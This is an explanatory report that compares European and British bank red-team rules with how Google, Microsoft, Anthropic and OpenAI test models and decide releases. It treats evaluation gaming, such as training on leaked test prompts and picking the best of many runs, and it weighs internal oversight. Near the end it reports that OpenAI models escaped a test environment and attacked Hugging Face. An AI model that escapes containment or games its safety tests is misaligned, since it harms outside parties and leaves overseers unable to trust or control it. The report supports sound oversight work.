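A test begins when the authority notifies the bank. Within three months the bank must name the person who will lead the test and say whether it wants to use its own testers. Within six months it must submit the scope, which lists the critical functions the testers will attack. The bank's management body must approve the scope, and then the authority must. The bank doesn't have to include every critical function, so the authority's approval is the main protection against a scope that avoids the weakest ones. The European Union also requires suppliers that run critical systems for a bank to cooperate with the test. In one of the American weapon tests, by contrast, the red team had to stay off the contractor's network.

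A control team, made up mostly of bank staff, manages the test. The European Commission wants this team to be as small as possible and have access to the management body. Outside the team, only the management body, the testers, the threat-intelligence provider and the authority should know about the test. The "blue team", the staff who defend the bank's systems, must not know, because knowing would make them more alert than usual. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for the banks that the ECB supervises as "significant", a bank can lose official recognition of the test if secrecy is breached.

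The control team also selects the testers and budgets for them. Before it signs a contract with an outside firm, it must show the authority that the firm meets the legal conditions, and it can't go ahead if the authority disagrees. The firm must normally supply a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references. These rules keep out incompetent firms, but a bank can still pick the more lenient of two competent ones, much as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

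Next, the threat-intelligence provider studies who might attack the bank and where the bank is exposed. This usually takes about four weeks. The provider proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. At most one of these may be based on a speculative future threat. The authority then has to approve the provider's report.

The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which the control team and the authority both approve. They then attack for at least 12 weeks, compared with the 41 hours that one American red team had. Every week they report their progress to the control team and the authority. The attack could interrupt payments or damage data, so the head of the control team may suspend it.

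If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can try the later stages of the attack. American programme officials dismissed some test results because the testers had received such help. In the European tests, the testers' plan covers leg-ups in advance and the authority must approve any additions, which should make it easier to tell what the testers managed on their own.

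When the attack ends, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders must write their own report and replay the attack with the testers, going through what each side did. The two groups also hold a "purple team" exercise (red and blue together), where they can try scenarios the testers had to abandon. These sessions let the engineers ask for details that the written report leaves out.

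The authority checks that both reports are complete. The bank then has eight weeks to submit a summary of the findings and a repair plan. For each finding, the European Commission requires the plan to include the root cause, the proposed fix, its priority and expected completion, who is responsible for it, and the risk of not carrying it out. Naming someone responsible for each fix makes it less likely that a known solution goes unused, as one did in the American weapons programmes.

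But the bank proposes its own completion dates, and the prescribed steps don't include a retest by outsiders. The European Union leaves the bank to check, using internal methods, that it has fully dealt with each weakness. The next compulsory test may be three years away and may cover different functions.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank ran the test according to the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test. A bank can receive an attestation even if its defences failed badly, and the authority can refuse one to a bank that broke the rules, however well its defences held. According to the ECB, the regular supervisors of significant banks assess the results and the repair plan separately.

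### When the attackers may be insiders

Banks classed as significant may never use their own staff as the attackers in these tests. Other companies selected for testing, such as smaller banks, stock exchanges and insurers, may do so under the following conditions.

| Rule | Legal text |
|---|---|
| The authority must approve the use of internal testers. | DORA, Article 27(2)(a) |
| The authority must verify that the company has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in both the design and the execution of the test. | DORA, Article 27(2)(b) |
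| The threat-intelligence provider must be external. | DORA, Article 27(2)(c) |
| The company must hire external testers every three tests. | DORA, Article 26(8) |
| Significant banks must use external testers only. | DORA, Article 26(8) |
| A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. | Technical standards, recital 27 |
| The internal team must have a leader and at least two other members, all employed by the company or its group's IT provider for the preceding 12 months. | Technical standards, Article 15(1) |
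| The company must disclose the use of internal testers in its initial plan, the red team's report and the summary of findings. | Technical standards, Article 15(3) |

A company that tests every three years can use its own testers twice in a row, so it may face an external red team only once in nine years. Adding one outsider to its own team doesn't meet the requirement for an external test. Using testers from its group's IT company doesn't either, because the European Commission counts them as internal.

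The European Union allows insiders "to take advantage of internal resources available at corporate level". It doesn't claim that they find more or fewer flaws than outsiders, and it doesn't explain the interval of three tests.

It also gives no reason for requiring outside threat intelligence, but the likely reason is that the provider strongly influences which enemy the testers imitate. A company that wrote its own scenarios could choose attacks it already knew how to stop, or overlook the same dangers as the people who built its defences. With an outsider supplying the scenarios, insiders can still use their knowledge of the systems. The head of the control team, who works for the company, still chooses among the scenarios, so the outsider doesn't fully control the test's design.

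An outside provider can also have conflicts of interest. One firm may supply both the threat intelligence and the testers, but the European Commission requires the two groups to be separate. The intelligence staff may not report to the testing staff, and they may not work on the company's defences at the same time.

A company must have a policy on internal testers' conflicts of interest and on who manages the test, but neither DORA nor the technical standards specify which manager the testers should answer to or who should decide their pay. An authority might object if the testers worked for the head of the systems they were attacking, but that would be at its discretion.

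### What British supervisors have published

The ECB's guide contains no test results, but the Bank of England and other regulators publish a yearly summary of findings from CBEST, a similar British programme that began in 2014. The summaries don't name the companies.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026, draws on 13 assessments and reports 469 successful tactics by the testers, or about 36 per assessment if the count covers the same 13. A tactic is a step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to another, so the total is not a count of separate flaws.

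Many of the weaknesses are basic and appear year after year. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) reported passwords and other credentials stored where many employees could open them, and called weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue". The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) and the 2025 edition both list networks without enough internal barriers and unprotected credentials on shared drives. All three also mention job advertisements or descriptions that gave attackers useful information, and gaps in monitoring that helped intruders go unnoticed.

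The tests also found defences that worked. The regulators' examples in 2023 included passwords that resisted cracking, staff who promptly reported simulated phishing, and security teams that removed the attackers before they could affect important services.

The recurring weaknesses suggest that lessons spread slowly, since regulators publish the reviews so that companies that weren't tested can learn from them. They don't prove that repairs failed, because each review covers the companies tested in the latest cycle, and a weakness reported in both 2023 and 2025 may have been found at different banks.

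None of the three reviews includes retest results or the number of repairs that worked. In the latest one, the Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness, and advises companies to check that a fix works and reduces their exposure. It also wants risk managers and internal auditors to oversee the repairs. In 2023 the regulators wrote that repair plans agreed with supervisors would remain the main way for tested companies to deal with their problems, but didn't report how many plans the companies had completed.

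The reviews include a self-assessment in which companies rate how well they gather and use threat intelligence. In 2023 and 2024, day-to-day intelligence operations were among the lowest-scoring areas. In 2025, most companies rated them as their strongest area, and scores beat their targets in every area. The companies may have improved or rated themselves more generously, or different companies may have taken part. The reviews include no outside scores that would show why the results changed.

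Neither the British reviews nor the EU documents compare the results of internal and external testers. Significant banks can't use internal testers, and their systems may be harder or easier to break into than those of smaller companies, so a comparison would have to account for that difference. For now, the EU's rotation rule rests on lawmakers' judgement, without published figures on how many flaws each kind of team finds.

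Britain's CBEST scheme uses accredited outside firms, and the Bank of England strongly encourages companies to change firms between tests, because a new firm brings different methods. Regulators will ask a company that keeps the same firm to explain why. The EU's rules on testers don't require significant banks to change firms, so a bank could hire the same one every time. But changing firms doesn't guarantee candour, as Gujarat's old audit system showed.

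### The same rules applied to AI releases

A bank's supervisor can follow a test without being invited, and it receives the red team's own report as well as the bank's summary. Leaving aside recent laws on AI audits, outside evaluators usually need an invitation to test an unreleased AI model. The public, however, learns less about tests of banks than about tests of AI models. A bank's testers may not disclose results without permission, and the British reviews include only common patterns, whereas a system card at least identifies the model its findings concern.

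The compulsory repair plan would be a larger change for AI developers. A system card may describe new safeguards, but it doesn't normally list every finding with a responsible person and an expected completion date. Some of the bank rules would be hard to apply to a model. A bank can move a password out of a shared spreadsheet, but an AI developer may not know why a model misbehaves and may only be able to make the behaviour rarer. The plan could still record what the developer tried, how much risk remains and who accepted that risk.

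The timing also differs because banks test systems already in use, so the repair plan doesn't determine whether customers get the product. A bank that ran the shortest permitted attack and used the full time allowed for every other step would take about 14 months to get from notification to repair plan, not counting the authority's own checks. An AI developer may release several models in that time, so a test of this length would suit the developer's company-wide security better than each new model. A shorter test of each model would need its own rule about which flaws must be fixed before release.

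Rotation would also need a different interval. AI developers often use internal and external testers on the same model. If outsiders had to test only every third model, two of every three models could reach the public without an outside test. The rule on mixed teams would be easier to adopt. It would require a developer that added a few outside experts to its own red team to call the result internal testing.

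## Internal testers kept apart from the model builders at Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

AI developers generally decide for themselves how far to separate their internal testers from the people who build their models, whereas a European bank needs a supervisor's approval to use its own staff as attackers in security tests. Google has hidden test questions from the builders. Microsoft has a central red team that tests products made by other groups. Anthropic relies more on written rules about who approves a model and how staff can report a broken commitment.

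### Google DeepMind's hidden questions

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has described two sets of safety tests. Development evaluations run throughout training and help the builders track their progress. A group outside the model development team runs assurance evaluations, which inform the release decision. In its guidance for other developers, Google writes that assurance evaluations usually take place at the end of a training run or another milestone, and that their data is strictly managed.

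Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes an information barrier between internal testers and model builders. (A model card is Google's shorter version of a system card.) The builders receive "high-level findings" but never see the prompts that testers give the model. They might learn, for instance, that the model gives dangerous advice too often when a user presents the request as fiction. The barrier is meant to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the particular questions in a test instead of the general behaviour that the testers want to measure.

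Suppose, for example, that a model gives harmful answers to 20% of all requests of a certain kind, and testers get 20 harmful answers from 100 such requests. If they hand over those 20 requests, the builders can train the model to refuse only those. If the testers only describe the kind of request, the builders have to write their own training examples. Suppose this lowers the rate across all such requests to 8%.

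| What the builders do | Harmful answers when the testers repeat the test | Harmful answers to 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | about 20 |
| Train on the 20 failed requests | 0 | about 20 |
| Train on their own examples | about 8 | about 8 |

The model in the second row gets a perfect score on the repeated test but is as dangerous as before. The model in the third row is much safer but scores worse, so a manager who saw only that test would release the wrong model. Real training is less clear-cut, since a model that learns to refuse 20 requests will probably refuse some similar ones too, but the repeated test can't measure how many.

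Even hidden questions become less reliable with repeated use. In a test of 100 requests, luck typically moves the count of harmful answers by about four. If the builders submit ten versions of the original model, all equally unsafe, and keep whichever scores best, that version will show about 14 harmful answers instead of 20 (assuming that luck affects each version separately). The score improves even though the model is no safer and nobody has seen the questions. The testers therefore have to limit how often the builders can use the test, or keep writing new questions.

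The barrier can also make repairs harder, because an engineer who can't see the failed request has to guess what went wrong. One compromise would be for testers to hand over some failed requests and replace them with new ones, though this uses up part of the test each time. The barrier also doesn't stop builders from neglecting flaws they know about. The American weapons programme had been told about all 20 of its flaws and fixed only 1.

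### What Google has published

Outsiders learn less about the assurance evaluations than about the builders' own tests. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind published figures from its development evaluations, including a 16.3 percentage point improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of text safety. It gave no figures for the assurance evaluations, saying only that the model met the launch thresholds for child safety and matched or outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro on content safety in general. If Google published both sets of scores on the same scale, a large gap between them would suggest that the builders had trained the model to pass their own tests.

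By April 2025 Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through assurance evaluations before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Until the report appeared, the public had only the company's word that the tests had happened and knew nothing about the results.

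Later model cards describe the arrangement differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) don't list assurance evaluations among their test types or mention hidden prompts. Both lists are explicitly incomplete, so Google may still use these methods. Both cards place the human red team outside the model development team. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the card for a model released in July, the red team belongs to Google's Trust & Safety organisation and passes high-level findings to the builders. The cards for the next two versions, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, describe the same separation.

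Inside a company, hidden test questions stay hidden only if colleagues keep them from one another. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with a stronger barrier. An outside evaluator tests a Gemini model without seeing its weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves), and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Cryptographic evidence supports this separation. The arrangement addresses the risk of leaked questions and could make a developer more willing to let outsiders test a valuable model. Someone still has to choose the evaluator, and Google still decides what to do about the findings.

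### Who at Google can stop a release

Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results for Deep Think and made the release decisions. The testers' findings therefore reached a body that could block the model, which many of the American red teams could not count on. But the council was internal, so the company was still judging its own product.

Google's *2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* names two other bodies, DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, and a Futures Council of senior Google staff, which also reviews them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on the most severe risks, is vaguer. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels may go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework doesn't identify that function, and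 its section on governance is three sentences long.

Some evidence suggests that test findings lead to action. Deep Think reached an early-warning threshold in tests of whether it could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed the next, more serious threshold, so it added protections as a precaution and released the model. Internal and external experts had contributed to the assessment, but the argument that the protections were sufficient came from within the company.

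It is much harder to find out whether testers have ever stopped the release of a Google model. A model card accompanies a release, so a model that the council refused to release would normally have no card.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. This central group attacks products from across the company, so it usually doesn't report to the engineers whose work it examines. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 exercises up to October 2024, covering over 100 products.

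One of their lessons is that testers have to examine the whole product, not only the model inside it. In an AI application that processed video, the team found an outdated software component with a well-known security flaw, which they would have missed if they had tested only the model's answers. Insiders have the advantage of being able to examine a product before customers get it, and testing the whole product answers CSET's complaint that red teams too often test models in isolation.

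The paper also recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair. Microsoft had used this method on Phi-3, a family of small language models. According to Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), a red team the company called independent looked for weaknesses during the later stages of training, and the builders created new training data in response. The rate of harmful answers fell significantly. This is evidence that the repairs worked, but Microsoft ran the tests on its own model, and the builders made their changes while the same red team was still giving them feedback. Testing the model with new questions from another group would have provided stronger evidence.

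Bullwinkel and colleagues use five case studies to illustrate the kinds of problem the team looks for. They don't report how many of the flaws from their 80 exercises Microsoft fixed, or whether a finding ever delayed a product.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on deploying a model with dangerous capabilities to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. They receive assessments of the model before and after the company adds protections. The red team can therefore supply evidence against a release, but the framework gives it no veto.

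### Anthropic's written powers

Anthropic has described its internal oversight in more detail than most developers have. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger protections for more dangerous models. The policy also created a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the company's compliance with it.

Under the October 2024 edition, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its protections were adequate. Anthropic also promised to ask internal teams for feedback on the reports behind these decisions, which let dissenters object before a decision as well as afterwards. The officer received reports of non-compliance and had to tell the board promptly about any non-compliance that posed a material risk of catastrophe. Staff could take complaints about the officer to a board member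 instead.

These powers are substantial, but the officer isn't independent of the builders. When that edition came out, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who succeeded another co-founder. Kaplan understands the technology and is senior enough to get the chief executive's attention. But he also shares responsibility for the research that produces the models, and a bank would probably not allow its chief risk officer to have a similar dual role.

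Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. An overview updated that July lists three ways for employees to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for harmful uses of Anthropic's services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the policy. The anonymous channel matters most for independence because a tester can use it without a manager's knowledge. In a small team, though, the details of a complaint may reveal who made it.

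Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it will continue to develop and deploy them. The report goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect members of the board, eventually a majority. That power doesn't let them order a repair or hire a tester. If a Risk Report described a serious weakness that management wouldn't fix, the trustees' surest response would be to elect directors who would, but Anthropic might release its next model before that happened.

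Some of these powers are publicly known to have been used. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. The Trust elected Jay Kreps, the head of a data company, to the board in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. Anthropic has admitted minor breaches of its own policy, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late.

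Less is documented about situations where a tester's interests would conflict with the company's. Anthropic doesn't say how many reports its channels have received or what share led to a change. A lack of reports could mean that the company keeps its promises or that employees don't trust the channel.

Anthropic also handles red-team results differently from the way Google handles the results of its assurance evaluations. When Anthropic commissions outside experts to test for violations of its usage policy, the results go to the teams that train the model and build its safeguards. It used advice on child grooming from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to adjust its detection systems and train its models, and added the warning signs from that advice to tests of future models. The builders can act quickly on detailed findings. But if they train on the same examples that later appear in the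 tests, a better score may mean as little as it did in the second row of the table above.

### Internal auditors for AI developers

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers also use internal auditors to check the testers. The auditors would report directly to the board, which would approve their plan of what to examine, so the builders wouldn't set the scope.

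Besides looking for flaws in a model, such auditors could check whether the company ran the tests it promised, whether the results were valid, and whether anyone overrode a rule to release a product. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three levels, which differ in cost and in how soon the results go out of date.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How quickly results go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
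|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Quickly | High | High |
| Systems around the model | Access controls, monitoring, response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, how staff escalate concerns, whether the board gets the facts | Slowly | Low | Low |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and have to be repeated as models and attack methods change. Governance audits are cheaper, and they could have caught the kind of failure that GAO found in weapons programmes, where everyone knew about a flaw and nobody fixed it. But they can't show whether a model is safe, because a company might follow all its rules and still release a dangerous model if its tests were poor.

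The developer also has to decide whom to employ. An in-house team knows the company and keeps its secrets, but depends on it for income. An outside firm may be more credible, but the developer must share sensitive information with more people. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists. The chief auditor could see everything, while each specialist would see only what the job required.

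Auditors need interviews, incident records, test results and sometimes the code itself to find out what actually happens, because policies and organisation charts describe only what is supposed to happen. This access increases the risk that secrets leak. Gomez and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce that risk, such as giving auditors access for a limited time or having them work in a secure room that no data can leave.

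Timing is harder to solve. Companies often plan internal audits a year ahead, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that pace, a yearly audit would miss the period before two of every three releases. Quarterly or continuous audits would keep up better, but they would take engineers and safety staff away from their work more often. A developer could audit its governance once a year and its model tests before each important release.

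Gomez and colleagues haven't tried their design in an AI company, so its effect on the number of flaws found or fixed is unknown. The experiments on internal auditors give some reason to doubt that reporting to the board is enough to make them candid. Gomez and colleagues also cite earlier work by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who worried about keeping auditors independent in fast-moving companies still run by their founders.

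### How common these arrangements are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%.

Independent oversight was especially rare. Only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, which earned it 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 got 25% for mentioning a related role, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. For many decisions, including pauses in development, it was unclear who had final authority or a veto.

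Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had promised in writing, which can differ from what they do. Publicly traded companies normally have internal auditors, so Google's parent and Microsoft almost certainly have them, whatever their AI policies contain. Microsoft's framework mentions internal audit and board oversight. Outsiders can't tell whether these auditors examine the safety of AI models or mostly deal with accounts and ordinary computer security.

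Some of the scores are also out of date because Anthropic and Google have since revised their policies. Google's revision added the three-sentence description of its governance, but that wouldn't help a tester work out whom to approach about a dangerous model.

The governance scores suggest that better arrangements are feasible. A company that copied the best existing practice on each governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in any of the four areas Stelling and colleagues examined. Companies can appoint a risk officer or let an auditor report to the board without first solving a scientific problem.

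### One employer, one share price, one deadline

Moving testers to another department changes their immediate managers, but the same chief executive usually runs both departments. The testers may hope for promotion into the team they are examining, or may have friends there. Internal auditors are pressured to change their findings even though their profession has had rules about independence for decades. AI red teams have no such well-established rules to cite when a manager pressures them.

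Employees of AI companies often own shares or options as well. If a tester has shares worth $1 million and a delayed release would cut their value by 2%, reporting a flaw that causes the delay would cost the tester $20,000. Owning shares can also be a reason for caution, because a disaster after release could cost far more. But the loss from a delay comes at once, while the disaster may never happen or may happen after the tester has sold. Anthropic's trustees don't have this conflict, but they are much further from the tests than the employees who do.

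Deadlines affect even testers who feel free to report anything. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of its documents, dates Gemini 3.6 Flash to 21 July 2026, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September. Google may have started testing each model long before its release, but three releases in six weeks leave little time for a slow investigation. For 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind based most of its assessment of severe risks on results from an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered more capable overall, and did extra tests only on cyberattacks. For 3.7 Flash, it assessed all the main risks again. Reusing results is reasonable if two models are alike, and it frees testers for models that are more likely to be dangerous. But Google itself judges whether they are alike, usually with a launch date approaching.

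## OpenAI: safety testers placed under the research division

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president for both research and safety, whereas Google DeepMind keeps some of its safety tests outside the team that builds its models. Within three months OpenAI had restricted work on one powerful model and cancelled the release of another because of what its own tests had found. But the company was also under growing outside pressure, so the effect of the reorganisation is hard to isolate.

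### Who tested models and who decided

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, contains the company's rules for its most dangerous models. In the first edition, OpenAI assigned a Preparedness team to evaluate models, forecast new risks and run safety drills. The team reported to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company that advises its leaders and board.

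By 2026 the team's tests were part of Safety Systems' work, a department Johannes Heidecke had led since 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) also lists model alignment, or getting a model to do what people intend, among Heidecke's responsibilities. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to carry out the framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). Two months later, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

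OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (second edition, 2025) describes the steps from a test result to a release decision. Staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and summarise the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached one of two danger levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A "High" model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by human experts or an outside evaluation.

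OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. The group reads a second report on those safeguards and recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation.

The testers had less independence than these layers suggest. The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders, and OpenAI wants its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it thinks a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. But employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a tester has some chance of noticing if a finding became milder as it was reported upward.

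The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI (2025). In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that it would become an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with authority to delay a release. California's attorney general made such a committee part of a binding agreement when he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI therefore probably couldn't abolish the committee without opposition, though it can reorganise its testers whenever it likes.

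Research managers may already have been in charge of safety before July. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* relays a report by The Information that chief executive Sam Altman had stopped overseeing safety directly and had handed it to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Intelligibberish is a minor website, so this is weak evidence. If the report is right, the July change moved the safety teams one level further down within research, a smaller change than the headlines implied.

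### Shorter tests before the reorganisation

Complaints about rushed testing at OpenAI began at least two years before the reorganisation. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model released that May, into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

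In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The Decoder, a technology news site, covered the complaint alongside the new edition of the framework. Heidecke replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also credited automation for the shorter testing times.

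The reply is plausible for tests a computer can repeat, and OpenAI's framework calls for automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, with occasional deep dives to check those tests. But an automated test checks only for flaws somebody has already thought of. A red team with only a few days will miss flaws too, as the hurried American weapons testers probably did.

In February 2026 there was a different argument over the framework's wording. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that the company had failed to add the safeguards its framework required against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex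 had not been shown to have this ability.

The framework's wording leaves some doubt. Its table mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk. The requirement beside that description, for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use, isn't limited to models with that capability. OpenAI could act on its own reading, whereas a bank that read a testing rule in its own favour would have to persuade its supervisor.

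The short tests and this dispute both came before July 2026, so the old structure isn't an example of testers having all the time and authority they needed.

### The July reorganisation

On 10 July Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving. Chen had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment. Glaese became vice president of research and safety and answers to Chen. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

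| Role | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain (at first as interim head) |
| Manager above the head of safety | Mark Chen, by one report | Mia Glaese, who answers to Chen |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | Preparedness team under Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leads for each subject, all under Jain, by OpenAI's account |
| Advice on release | Safety Advisory Group | Safety Advisory Group |
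| Release decision | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Safety and Security Committee of the board |

The reorganisation didn't change the bottom half of the table. Later that month, OpenAI promised to take its review of a security incident to both the advisory group and the board's committee. The reorganisation did affect who prepares the evidence these bodies see, and who decides the pay and careers of the people preparing it.

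Chen gave two reasons. He wrote in his memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He also said in a statement to Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

The second reason fits the US Air Force's experience, where findings from distant testers reached developers late. A safety team that first sees an AI model a week before launch can ask for a delay or an extra filter, while a team involved from the beginning can ask for different training. OpenAI also put its testers under Glaese, who came from alignment work, rather than someone who had only worked on making models more capable.

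Critics respond by asking what happens when safety and speed conflict. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article by aidatumpoint, describes Heidecke as the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years but considers the new structure more important than the number of departures. *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, in Tom's Guide, weighs the promise of earlier influence against the loss of an independent counterweight.

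The critics have a point, because when two departments disagree about a launch, somebody above them has to hear both sides, and this usually leaves a record. A manager who runs both can settle the disagreement before the Safety Advisory Group or the board hears of it. She may settle it well, but she is also responsible for getting the next model finished. Chen's first reason strengthens the critics' case, since with faster releases a manager must choose more often between a deadline and another week of tests.

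Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Press accounts of the 2026 reorganisation repeated the phrase. His criticism is evidence of a long-running complaint about OpenAI's culture, but he made it two years before Glaese took over the safety teams.

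The company also lost people who knew the old system. Joshua Achiam, whose Mission Alignment team OpenAI had dissolved in February, resigned a few days before the news about Heidecke, according to Gizmodo. Sandhini Agarwal, who was running the Safety Advisory Group in the spring of 2025, also left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* describes these exits as part of a wider turnover of executives as the company prepared to go public. If the quality of OpenAI's testing changed after July, the loss of experienced staff could be as much a cause as the change in reporting line.

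### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its areas of work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the change streamlining.

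OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson added that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The site admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

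In both versions, different senior people are responsible for different risks. The versions differ on whether those people still form a team, which matters because some dangers span more than one subject. A model that is moderately good at hacking and can also work unsupervised for days may be more dangerous than either ability alone suggests, and a specialist in one subject could miss the combination. If all the leads report to Jain, she can assess the risks together, but she has many other duties, whereas a head of preparedness had this as a main task.

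The Next Web also gives the case for splitting up the work. A central team can become a place where colleagues file warnings and forget them, and the people writing the assessments may be far from the people who understand the model. Putting a biology specialist beside the engineers could speed up repairs, but it would also make the specialist more like the kind of tester that the National Academies committee considered barely independent.

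OpenAI could settle much of the question of its testers' independence by publishing a list of who writes the capability reports, who can object to them, and who hired and pays those people. This information is more important than whether the group is still called "Preparedness".

### The August restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after internal evaluations suggested the model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

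OpenAI announced more changes on 18 August. It had paused some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also required closer monitoring of its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing they need, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* adds that OpenAI isolated its models more strictly and temporarily slowed testing.

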